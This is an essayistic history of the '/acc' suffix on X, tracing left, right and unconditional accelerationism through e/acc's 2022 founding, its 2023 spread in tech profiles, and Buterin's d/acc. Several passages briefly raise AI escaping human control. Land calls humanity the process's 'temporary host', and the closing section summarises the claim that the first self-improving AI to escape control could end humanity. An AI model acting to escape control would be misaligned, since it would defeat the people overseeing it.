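# "/acc" labels on X: their origin, their spread in 2023 and their offshoots

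## The accelerationist factions that first used "/acc", 2008 to 2021

On X, formerly Twitter, some users end their display name with a short tag such as "e/acc" or "d/acc". The display name appears above a user's posts, and users can change it freely. It is separate from the handle, which is the account's unique name beginning with @, and from the bio, the short self-description on a user's profile.

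"Acc" is short for "accelerationism" or "acceleration", and what comes before the slash names the variety. E/acc is effective accelerationism, a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. Its name echoes effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Part of the EA movement works on risks from AI.

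Bloggers were using the "/acc" suffix by early 2017, before e/acc existed, to distinguish the factions of accelerationism. Accelerationism is a family of views that intensifying capitalism or technology is the way to get past the present order, or that nobody can stop this intensification. Most participants were academics, critics and anonymous bloggers, and they disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether anyone could act on the theory.

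### A critic's word

Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, gave "accelerationism" its philosophical sense to attack the idea it named, first in a 2008 blog post and then in the 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Noys had in mind several French books of the 1970s, above all *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. The market breaks up old customs and loyalties as it spreads, and Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path might lead further into it instead of away from it. They answer with a phrase borrowed from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Noys summed up the attitude as "the worse the better".

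According to *A Marxist heresy?*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, people who liked what Noys had described turned his critical term into the name of a positive idea. They argued that modern life is a "frenetic standstill", in which everything speeds up and nothing changes, and that the way out is to push through capitalist acceleration and beyond it.

Much of this happened on blogs, around the financial crash of 2008. *Nowhere Fast*, a January 2023 essay on Mattie Colquhoun's blog Xenogothic, describes a loose group of bloggers who wanted to know why culture and wages stood still while capitalism sped up, and why the crash had brought no new order. Alex Williams took the most extreme position in the group, writing that capital is a machine with "almost no relation to humanity whatsoever" and that theorists should stop studying it from the human point of view. The annotated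 reading list Neon Vagabond preserves extracts from that post and from another blogger's reply, *Nihilism without negativity*. The blogger noted a difference that mattered later, which was that the philosopher Nick Land saw capital as the only agent that counted, while Williams thought people had to help capital turn into something else. The blogger then asked what form such help could take.

### The manifesto, Land, and the split into l/acc and r/acc

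Williams gave an answer in 2013, in the *Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, which he wrote with Nick Srnicek. It opens with the crises facing global civilisation, starting with climate breakdown, and soon turns to the left's failure to address them. The manifesto argues that neoliberal governments pressed on after the crash despite the damage, partly because the left offered no alternative. Left-wing parties could propose only a return to Keynesian economics, although the conditions that had made post-war social democracy possible were gone. Activists outside the parties had retreated into what Srnicek and Williams call folk politics: local projects, direct action and leaderless assemblies, which create small, temporary refuges from a global, abstract system.

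Srnicek and Williams's alternative, called left accelerationism or l/acc, is for the left to take over existing infrastructure, science and economic modelling and use them for different ends. They cite Project Cybersyn, the computer network with which Chile's socialist government tried to manage industry in the early 1970s. They want funding and institutions, and they accept some authority from above so long as people control it collectively. They argue that capitalism once drove technology forward but now holds it back, so a post-capitalist society would restart progress as well as share its benefits.

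Land's doctrine goes back to the 1990s, when he was at the University of Warwick and led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a philosophy collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and jungle music. His plainest statement of it, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), starts from control engineering. A thermostat or the governor on a steam engine works by negative feedback, correcting the system when it drifts. In positive feedback, each change enlarges the next. Land sees capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce pays for industry and industry gives commerce more to sell, so the system moves further and further from where it began.

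Land counts artificial intelligence as part of the same process. He argues that markets already handle more information than any person could, and that the machines they fund will eventually outthink the people who built them. In this view, mankind is the process's "temporary host, not its master". Deliberation is slow, and he argues that each turn of the circuit leaves less time for it, so that by the time the public starts to debate acceleration, "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long."

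Right accelerationism, or r/acc, supports this escalation even if it goes beyond human control. Land tied it to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that took its ideas from the blogger Curtis Yarvin and wants chief executives to run small states as companies. Land thinks democracy and egalitarian policy slow the process. This is in tension with the idea that nobody can stop the process, because an unstoppable process should not need political support.

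The two factions disagree about whether technology can be separated from capitalism. Srnicek and Williams want the left to take over technology, which requires that the two be separable. Land told the *Guardian* in 2017 that this idea was "a deep theoretical error". Mark Fisher, a critic who had belonged to the Warwick group and later moved left, thought that Land had kept only half of Deleuze and Guattari's account, in which capitalism breaks up old social forms and props up substitutes at the same time. Fisher pointed to companies like Microsoft and Walmart, which dominate markets more than they compete in them. He also pointed out that Land had foreseen capital throwing off its human mask, but what arrived was Apple computers and cute pop songs to advertise them. This is a fair criticism of Land's forecasts of the 1990s, but it leaves open whether anyone could do what the manifesto proposes.

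Neither side believed in making capitalism worse until people revolt, although this was the view outsiders most often attributed to them. The misreading persisted, and Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" from their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, which argues for automation, shorter working hours and a basic income.

It is unclear who first shortened the factions' names to a letter and "/acc". Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) dates the split into left and right to the mid-2010s. By March 2017 the blogger Edmund Berger was writing "left-accelerationism (L/ACC)" and "right-accelerationism (R/ACC)", the usual way to introduce an abbreviation that readers may not know. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wrote the manifesto, had by then stopped using the word "accelerationism", so for them, at least, l/acc was a name that other people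 used.

### Unconditional accelerationism

Berger was arguing for a faction that rejected both, unconditional accelerationism (u/acc), which holds that no political programme can steer the process. Vincent Garton, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, posted "Acceleration Without Conditions" on 8 March 2017 and "The Missing Homeostat" ten days later. Berger's essay, Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), followed on 28 March, and in the comments Berger referred a reader to both of Garton's posts. Some accounts credit u/acc to Colquhoun, but Colquhoun's first contribution, Xenogothic's *Fragment on the Event of "Unconditional Acceleration"* (2018), came out more than a year after Garton's first post. In a March 2019 primer to u/acc, Colquhoun treats that post as the original statement.

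It is less clear whether Garton also invented the phrase. In April 2017, the blog Synthetic Zero printed extracts from his *Leviathan Rots* and introduced him as an advocate of what "he and some of the fun people on the internets" were calling unconditional accelerationism. Xenogothic dates the u/acc blogs to 2016–18. The name may well have circulated among friends on Twitter before Garton wrote about it.

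The first complaint against u/acc was that it "lacks praxis". Praxis is the Marxist word for action guided by theory, and to a left-wing reader a theory without it is nearly useless. Berger partly accepted this criticism on Synthetic Zero. He thought any attempt by a mass movement, a party or a state to take control of the process was hopeless, but he didn't object to action in itself.

Berger's argument starts from Marx's formula for capital, M–C–M′. A capitalist spends money (M) on a commodity (C), sells it for more money (M′), and begins again with the larger sum. He thinks this positive feedback spreads. Growing production creates trade networks, which open new markets. New technology lowers prices and so brings in more buyers. The movement of people, goods and money strains customs, firms and governments, and each of these changes speeds up the others.

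Berger next turns to control and, following the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, describes civilisation as a set of hierarchies that work only while someone at the top can keep track of what goes on below. Planners need to see, count and classify what they govern, and they lose the ability to do so as society grows more complex. Berger adds that flexible or decentralised planning fails for the same reason.

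He uses the work of the cybernetician Ross Ashby to show how badly control scales. Ashby built homeostats, devices that adjust one another until all of them settle. Four fully interconnected homeostats with 25 states each have 25⁴, or 390,625, joint configurations, and could find a balance in a couple of seconds. A hundred of them would have 25¹⁰⁰, roughly 6 × 10¹³⁹, and searching those would take far longer than the age of the universe. Ashby's remedy was to cut variety by using fewer parts and connections.

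An accelerationist would see this remedy as a trap, because a left or right programme that wanted a stable society to govern would have to decelerate. It would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money, block new technology, and keep tools out of people's hands. Berger expects no such programme to succeed for long. He predicts that decisions will pass down to smaller firms and finally to individuals, and suggests that people who want to act should go along with this shift by trading outside the state's reach, leaving institutions instead of capturing them, and using cryptography.

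Ashby's number is the most striking part of the argument but the least reliable, because it assumes that every device connects to every other and that the group finds its balance by chance. Firms and governments connect to a limited number of others, and they remember what failed. One commenter asked why any left accelerationist should accept that results about such systems apply to human beings, who evolved to handle enormous complexity with simple rules of thumb. Berger is better supported by an older point from James Scott and followers of Friedrich Hayek, that knowledge is scattered through an economy and that corporate and government planners never collect enough of it. That is a reason to expect planning to go badly, but u/acc's argument depends on planning being impossible. Berger says that control fails "in the long-run" but gives no date, so even a government that steered technology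 well for fifty years would not be evidence against his claim.

Garton reached the same conclusion by a different argument in "Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis" (June 2017), which survives in extracts on Neon Vagabond. The essay criticizes the question "What is to be done?", the title of Lenin's pamphlet. Garton writes that the question is being answered both by those who want things to get worse before they improve and by Srnicek, Williams and "other managerialists", who think the right political leadership can make things better directly. Both answers assume that human purposes set the course of the world, which he denies. He also rejects "Do nothing" as another answer to the same question, and a dull one. Instead he proposes "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". People may pursue whatever they find good or interesting, as long as they understand that their efforts serve a larger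 process whose ends are not theirs. Garton calls this freedom antipraxis.

Garton was just as critical of the right. *Leviathan Rots* criticizes the "patchwork" that Land borrowed from Yarvin, a world of tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign states, as still reflecting an obsession with the state, since dividing one state into many would leave people living under states. Garton expected the state as a form to decay.

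The most serious objection to u/acc came from a reader commenting on Berger's essay, who revived the philosopher Ray Brassier's criticism of Land. The reader argued that a movement that gives up strategy is still subject to other people's strategies, and that some group with a plan will take over the forces the movement has helped release and steer them out of others' sight. Berger replied that accusing u/acc of handing power to inhuman forces misses the point, because the theory says those forces already have it. This is a good reply to someone who merely finds the theory bleak, but it does not address the worry that people with a plan will take control of those forces.

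Berger, one of the two founding writers of u/acc, also mentioned that he came from an activist background and was still very engaged in activism, especially on ecological issues. Although u/acc was a doctrine against collective steering, he saw no contradiction, because for him it described how systems change over time and left open how anyone should live.

Colquhoun spent several years trying to clear up the confusion. The 2018 Xenogothic fragment argues that readers of Deleuze and Guattari had given too much power to the "we" who are supposed to accelerate the process, when the advice was to enter into it. Many people still took antipraxis to mean "do nothing" in 2020, so Colquhoun described it in a Xenogothic post that year as practice outside the institutions, such as parties, that usually decide what counts as political action. Colquhoun also regretted the hostility to Srnicek and Williams.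 The post refers to Garton's argument as his "old position".

### More letters, and a ruined word

More prefixes appeared from 2017. Aria Dean proposed "blacceleration", or bl/acc, in *Notes on Blacceleration*, published that year in the art journal e-flux. Dean argued that slavery had treated Black people as both capital and human beings, so accelerationists who set capital against the human had overlooked people who were already both. Gender accelerationism, or g/acc, comes from "Gender Accelerationism: A Blackpaper" (2018) by the pseudonymous writer n1x. The Blackpaper argues that technology is separating femininity from reproduction and will thereby dissolve gender, and it compares trans women to machines that have to pass as human. Around 2019 and 2020, bloggers such as Parallax Optics and Meta-Nomad discussed z/acc, a theory of accelerating collapse.

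By this time the suffix was no longer tied to any one dispute, and anyone could attach it to a position or a joke. Colquhoun titled a March 2019 post "Do U (Even) /Acc, Bro?" and later wrote notes on "Badiou/Acc", named after the French philosopher Alain Badiou.

The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 had called for accelerationism in his manifesto. After the attack, more people knew the term as a white-supremacist strategy of provoking social collapse than as a school of philosophy.

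By then the old factions were shrinking. Srnicek and Williams had stopped using the name, and Williams had deleted the blog where he first worked out his ideas. Colquhoun found that even self-described accelerationists seldom knew the theory's claims, and wrote on Xenogothic in January 2023, when e/acc was already on Twitter, that a once lively scene had "now dried up completely".

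## How "e/acc" entered display names, and what the press made of it

E/acc began in a different part of Twitter from the old factions. A few pseudonymous users, among them Beff Jezos (a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos) and Bayeslord, used to talk at three or four in the morning in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, with at most about twenty people present. In a later Space, from early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), they recalled bonding over their dislike of effective altruists and AI safety. Bayeslord was also worried by a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, taking it to mean that keeping civilisation stable could require worldwide surveillance and a world government. Meanwhile Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire most closely associated with effective altruism, was starting to influence politics.

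Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the earliest known uses of the name to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three accounts took credit on Twitter for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". One of them, "swarthy", published a newsletter on 31 May that defined e/acc at length and distinguished it from EA and right accelerationism. Jezos also announced e/acc on Twitter, and later admitted that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post.

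On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine more fully in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself to take in and use up more of that energy. From this they conclude that the universe favours futures with more life and intelligence, and that evolution and capitalism are examples of this process. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because competition moves resources to the organisations most useful to civilisation. They prefer markets to planning because of Fisher's theorem in genetics, which states that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that regulators rely on models too simple for the system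 they want to control. They therefore want people to speed the process up, towards what they call the technocapital singularity. In their account, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the intelligence that spreads to the stars may be a machine's.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people ought to do. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe" and will return nutrients to the soil. Fisher's theorem doesn't justify this move, because variety helps a population adapt to whatever selects among its members, and that adaptation need not be good for anyone.

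The founders meant the name as a joke. Jezos says in the diyhpl.us transcript that EA was popular, "and we decided to troll them a bit", and that someone called Zesty came up with "e/acc". Zesty was presumably swarthy, whose handle was @zestular. The "/acc" suffix was also part of the joke, since Twitter already had left, right and unconditional camps and "e" added another prefix to the series. Some people were tired of these labels by then. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword" and guessed that this was unavoidable for Twitter subcultures.

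Bayeslord called e/acc a "joke label" for beliefs many people already held. The founders were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they posted their principles and left the rest vague. Bayeslord thought the vagueness had helped by giving critics less to attack. It also let people adopt the label without agreeing to much.

### Who added it, and where

On 28 July 2023, Business Insider ran an article by Hasan Chowdhury whose headline called e/acc "Silicon Valley's favorite obscure theory" and said that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had embraced it. On 7 September, The Irish Times reported that e/acc had "begun popping up in user profiles" on X, and that Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had both added it to theirs.

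The reports are less exact about where in the profile the label appeared. In *E/acc rising*, written for the newsletter Dirt in December 2023, Michelle Santiago Cortés says that it had reached the "bios and display names" of people like Andreessen and Tan, but not which of them used it in which place. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) places Andreessen's in his bio. Jezos clearly had the label in his display name, since *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quotes an account called "Beff Jezos — e/acc".

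Readers have to open a profile to see a bio, but a display name appears on every post, so a few busy accounts with the label in their display names could make it seem more common than it is.

It is less certain who else adopted the label. The writer Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, lists Andreessen, Tan, Chris Prucha of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee of the software company Intercom, and the science investor and former US official Jim O'Neill as people whose attention e/acc had caught. Asparouhova says some of them added the label to their display names and bios, but doesn't say which. Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive with a fraud conviction, often appears in lists of adopters too. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes a Business Insider article of 30 December that counts Shkreli among the "unlikely characters" drawn to the movement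 but doesn't mention a profile.

Santiago Cortés thought, from the profiles, that many people using the label were well-connected in Silicon Valley but that "many more are just regular users", who perhaps hoped to be grouped with people like Andreessen and Tan.

The best-known account with the label was pseudonymous until the start of December 2023, when Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* named its owner as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon, a physicist, had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup, in 2022. Reporters matched details Jezos had let slip to public facts about Verdon, then had a forensic laboratory compare recordings of the two voices. Verdon confirmed in an interview that the account was his. Forbes said Jezos's growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest. Pirate Wires (2023),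 a technology newsletter, objected that Forbes had exposed Verdon against his wishes and got the interview while he was under "extreme emotional duress".

### From a tag to a movement

The Irish Times wrote that Andreessen and Tan had "signalled their support" by adding the tag, but said only that they "appear to be" among the philosophy's proponents. Later summaries often omit this qualification and say that the investors explicitly endorsed e/acc by changing their profiles.

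By December the European press was covering e/acc too. In *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, an article for the startup news site Sifted, Smith (2023) called it a "profile badge of honour" for the kind of founder who used to post pictures of bored apes, the cartoon collectibles of the cryptocurrency boom. The founding posts came out in the middle of 2022, and Andreessen had the label in his profile before his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared in October 2023, so Smith is wrong to say that the manifesto inspired the subculture. Mother Jones correctly describes e/acc as beginning with a few anonymous accounts and culminating in the manifesto, although it dismisses e/acc as a "trendy new phrase passing itself off as an ideology".

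### What the people who used it believed

Andreessen described his position more tentatively than the press did. In the Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, he said, "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me." He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said the main problem since the 1970s had been too little growth and too little new technology, which made politics a fight over fixed resources. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos answered, "Nailed it."

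Andreessen's answer mentioned neither thermodynamics nor machine successors to humanity, yet the movement's most prominent founder accepted it as complete. Anyone who wanted faster economic growth could have given the same answer. So having "e/acc" in a profile doesn't show that someone held the views in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Tan's version of e/acc was milder still. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes his complaint to a YouTuber whose video had linked e/acc to older accelerationism: "I am a moderate Democrat and centrist and e/acc is nonpartisan." Tan said that e/acc was at its core technological optimism and that its supporters wanted to create as much abundance for people as possible. Xenogothic, an accelerationist of the older kind, took this as confirmation that e/acc was market optimism under a new name.

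The only figures on the politics of e/acc supporters come from an informal Twitter poll, which Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis. Respondents split about evenly between left and right. Asparouhova thinks the result may mean something because the movement was small and online, but anyone could answer and call themselves an effective accelerationist, and a Twitter poll mostly reaches the followers of whoever posts it. The result fits with Tan's remark, and with Jezos's claim that the fight between left and right was giving way to one between growth and degrowth. The poll doesn't measure how many supporters there were or the politics of those who didn't respond.

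Supporters also disagreed about safety and regulation. Jezos and Bayeslord said repeatedly that they supported work on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human aims, and Bayeslord was annoyed at people who claimed otherwise. But Arturo de Pablo, a Madrid founder whom Smith interviewed, explained e/acc as "Don't think about regulation, don't think about safety", because people would find out how to control the technology later. He called the EU's AI Act "complete nonsense". Erik Kannike, of an Estonian defence company, was trying to launch a European variant of the label and told Smith that the same law "brings regulatory clarity". Smith concluded that the two men's disagreement might keep e/acc from taking hold in Europe as it could in Silicon Valley.

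E/acc supporters did share opponents, calling people who expected an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who wanted technology to slow down "decels". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the label to naming one's university in a bio, because people want to be associated with something that reflects well on them. Thelot thought e/acc offered people in technology a way to say that "we're doing something really good and that we have a common enemy". On this account, the label is fairly reliable evidence of which side someone took in the arguments of 2023, but much weaker evidence of what they thought would happen with AI.

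The label was also easy to add or remove. It might have helped young founders raise money, since Andreessen and Tan decide which startups get funded, but nobody has shown that it did. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, calls both the EA and e/acc labels an easy way for people to brand themselves as a "deep-thinking do-gooder".

Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, saw the label on more and more profiles during 2023. He told Santiago Cortés that the people most attached to e/acc also built their identities around being founders or "builders". Bashir granted that labels could help sort opinions, but he doubted that so many of them would be useful for long, since people can "just have opinions on things" without labeling themselves.

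Others made fun of the labels. One Twitter user called them "pronouns for tech people", and another compared them to "Tumblr girls playing with new genders". The joke works because many of the investors and founders who used the labels would have laughed at pronouns in a bio. TodePond's *e/acc towards what?* calls e/acc a "gang sign" that men in technology put in their Twitter bios "to feel young again".

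Still, some people were plainly sincere about the label. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the Turing Church blogger looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He recognised in e/acc subjects such as mind uploading and space settlement, which he and others had once discussed on the extropian mailing lists, an earlier meeting place for technological optimists. Even so, he described himself as a radical libertarian who was more moderate in practice.

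Jezos said he designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity" to cheer up talented friends who were depressed by reading about AI doom. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he argues that memes come before capital and technology, because culture shapes what people buy and vote for. If he was right, people who added the label as a joke could still help recruit others, whether or not they had read the theory.

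The most prominent people who used the label had the power to act on its ideas. On 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a similar programme, under his own name. It listed stagnation, central planning and "blind deference to tradition" among its enemies. A month later, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and Jezos advised readers to "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". In December, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, mentioned "effective acceleration" when she told a defence conference that breaking things was too dangerous an approach to AI. Business Insider reported that in January 2024 Andreessen accused the "AI safety movement" of faking grassroots support for a ban on open-source language models.

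All of this is a reason to take Andreessen seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the other people with the label. He would have had the same money and readers without it, and he had been publishing pro-technology manifestos since 2011.

### How many there were

Nobody seems to have published a count of the accounts with "e/acc" in their display names. The press called the movement "growing" based on a few famous users and what reporters themselves saw on X.

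The existing numbers measure other things, such as followers and likes. The Jezos account had 67,100 followers in December 2023, according to Santiago Cortés, but people follow accounts out of curiosity or dislike as well as agreement. Bayeslord said that the label "went viral", but the 2022 posts that Know Your Meme collected as examples had only around 200 likes each after several months. A shop sold e/acc merchandise, but a commenter on Language Log pointed out that this was poor evidence of a large or organised movement, because anyone could put a shop online in a few hours with ChatGPT's help.

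An accurate count of e/acc users would be hard to make now because X has no public history of display names. A researcher would need copies of a large sample of profiles saved at several dates in 2022 and 2023, and would have to decide how to treat parodies and people who used the label insincerely. Without such a count, we can reasonably say that e/acc was conspicuous among people who worked in or wrote about technology, but we can only guess whether two thousand people used it or fifty thousand.

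### Who kept it

Andreessen seems to have dropped "e/acc" from his bio less than three months after the manifesto. Business Insider wrote on 5 January 2024 that he "at one time" had it there, which implies that it was gone by then.

People kept using the term after it was gone from his profile. Cambridge Dictionary's blog post *New words* (2024) listed "e/acc" and "decel" together on 29 July 2024. Its example sentence for "e/acc", taken from the same Business Insider article, called it "an obscure but growing movement". After Donald Trump won the US presidential election that November, Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, used the phrase "effective accelerationism" in commenting on the result, and several investors welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation. People were using the name in argument, which doesn't show that they were putting it back in their profiles.

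By 2026 *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the movement as "for the most part, dead" and hardly mentioned on Twitter. The post argues that believing in AI had once set people apart, and that the label lost its point once everyone agreed that AI mattered and many had come to resent it. This is one writer's impression, and its chronology is loose. It dates the adding of "e/acc" to profiles to around the summer of 2024, a year after newspapers had reported it. Still, the explanation fits, because people used the label mainly to show membership.

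A commenter on the post gave a different explanation, that e/acc's supporters had less to campaign about because e/acc had tied itself to Trump's movement and got the unregulated technology industry it asked for. The two explanations are compatible, and neither includes data on profiles.

The same commenter said that Verdon had debated Vitalik Buterin a month earlier, Verdon for e/acc and Buterin for d/acc. So Verdon, at least, was still speaking for e/acc in public, but it is unclear whether his display name or Tan's still carried the label in 2026, or whether Andreessen ever put it back.

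## The other "/acc" labels, and what they took from the old ones

By the autumn of 2023 e/acc had so many variants that people joked about them. On 7 September a Twitter user posted "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". The post imitates music fans who challenge a stranger in a band's T-shirt to name ten of its songs. "Fork" is a programming term for a variant that splits off from an original. That December Santiago Cortés wrote that there were "at least seven forks or sub-labels within e/acc alone" and joked that the musician Grimes was probably crafting another, with an "x" and some numbers in it. Cortés didn't name the seven, so the count can't be checked.

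The labels l/acc, r/acc and u/acc are forerunners of e/acc, though people sometimes list them among its forks. Bloggers were using all three by 2017, five years before e/acc. There is no sign that anyone revived them in 2023. In January of that year, Colquhoun thought the old scene had dried up, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, found accelerationism "less and less claimed as a position in debates", except by far-right attackers and e/acc.

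It is harder to say what b/acc and h/acc mean, because neither seems to have a founding post like e/acc's that explains what the letter stands for. Several words would fit each letter, so choosing one would be a guess. B/acc is a different label from bl/acc, Aria Dean's "blacceleration" of 2017.

Def/acc has a clearer origin. It is the name of a programme at Entrepreneur First (EF), a company that backs people who want to found startups. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, advertised the programme in the introduction to a podcast interview in 2024. Cute/acc came from the philosophers. It is short for *Cute Accelerationism*, a 2024 book by Amy Ireland and Maya B. Kronic, and has nothing to do with technology policy.

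| Label | Expansion | First documented use | Author | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | effective accelerationism | 31 May 2022 | swarthy, Beff Jezos, Bayeslord | Develop AI and other technology as fast as possible |
| d/acc | defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential acceleration | 27 November 2023 | Vitalik Buterin | Speed up technology that protects people without concentrating power |
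| def/acc | defensive acceleration | 2024 | Entrepreneur First | Help founders build defensive technology |
| cute/acc | cute accelerationism | By February 2024 | Amy Ireland and Maya B. Kronic | Treat cuteness as a force that changes the people who give in to it |
| b/acc, h/acc | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

### D/acc

D/acc is the only later label with a worked-out doctrine. Its author, Vitalik Buterin, co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain. Fortune (2023) presented his 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto from the previous month. The essay came out ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Buterin took the dismissal as a lesson in what happens when five people hold power in secret.

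Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought that its direction mattered as well as its speed. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars and the Great Leap Forward show up only as dips in a line that keeps rising. Buterin agreed that delay causes deaths, as with the slow approval of Covid tests and malaria vaccines. But he denied that the pursuit of profit alone would lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after engineers, companies and governments worked on them for decades out of concern for the climate. Buterin credited people's intentions for this rather than "an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'", a dig at Andreessen's manifesto.

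The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and Buterin asked readers to begin with defence. This refers to the difference between inventions that make it easier to attack people and those that make it easier to protect them. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, the idea in effective altruist literature of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. "Decentralisation" and "democracy" mean doing this without giving more power to a central authority.

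Buterin thinks that these meanings belong together because free societies last longer where defence is easy. He cites Switzerland, which is protected by mountains and devolves power to its cantons, and the stateless peoples of upland Southeast Asia, whose terrain also protected their independence. He contrasts them with the open Eurasian steppe, which produced the opposite kind of government. He chose examples that support his view, since mountains have also sheltered warlords.

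His other argument is better, and comes from experience with Gitcoin Grants, which lets small donors influence how a larger fund is divided among projects. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers, Buterin proposed that donors should also be able to pay to reduce a project's grant, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a leader are good at rewarding people and bad at punishing them. Defensive technology reduces their need to punish. For instance, the faster people can make vaccines, the less reason they have to punish those who spread a disease.

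Buterin distinguished four kinds of defence, two physical and two concerning information. The physical kinds are large-scale infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, such as the Starlink satellites that helped Ukraine stay online, and small-scale protection against disease. He separated the other two by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence deals with attacks that everyone agrees are wrong, such as a hacker emptying a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, while info defence deals with problems such as misinformation, where people disagree about what counts. He liked Community Notes, the X feature that adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

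Clean indoor air shows how d/acc is meant to work. *d/acc*, a follow-up essay (Buterin, 2025), imagines a new virus reaching a city in 2042. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Filters and ventilation already remove much of the virus that patients breathe out. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak disappears in two months.

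An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect three people. If filters halve that to 1.5, the outbreak still grows. If 60% of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. The 60% comes from a story and isn't a forecast, but the example fits all four words. An air filter is hard to use as a weapon, and in the story no government has to order anyone to stay at home.

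### His answer to the pessimists

Buterin took the fear of AI seriously. He called AI a new type of mind that could overtake ours, and cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that it would kill everyone at 5–10% on average. But he disagreed with many of the pessimists about the remedy. Some wanted a single international consortium to build the most advanced AI, which he thought would have a natural path to becoming a world government.

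Buterin also doubted that the public would accept one. In nine polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. He admitted that the polls were small. They presumably also reached many of his own followers, who are not a representative sample on monopoly because they follow the founder of a decentralised currency.

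He also distrusted the opposite plan, in which many companies build many AIs so that none can dominate. Ethereum's developers had tried to keep any one program from running most of their network, but it still took a deliberate campaign to cut the leading program's share from above 70% to under 45%. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead much faster than that program had. So he hoped that people would build tools that work closely with a human user, then link brains to computers, and eventually perhaps merge with them. He thought developers would also find this more appealing than being told "you should just stop".

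Buterin pitched d/acc to many different groups. He told e/acc supporters that it was "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective, and effective altruists that it was a re-branding of differential technology development. He wrote similar lines for six other groups, including libertarians and public health advocates. A label that suits so many people is easy to adopt for the wrong reasons, and by January 2025 he was complaining about users who called themselves d/acc but described their focus as "OFFENSE".

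### Only one try

One reader of the 2023 essay noticed that the problems in its success stories (smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer) all did harm for years before people fixed them. Buterin concluded that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next solves it. The reader objected that the first generation of superintelligence might kill everyone, leaving nobody to build the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, makes the same claim. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) summarises his view as the first AI that escapes control and starts to improve itself will end humanity.

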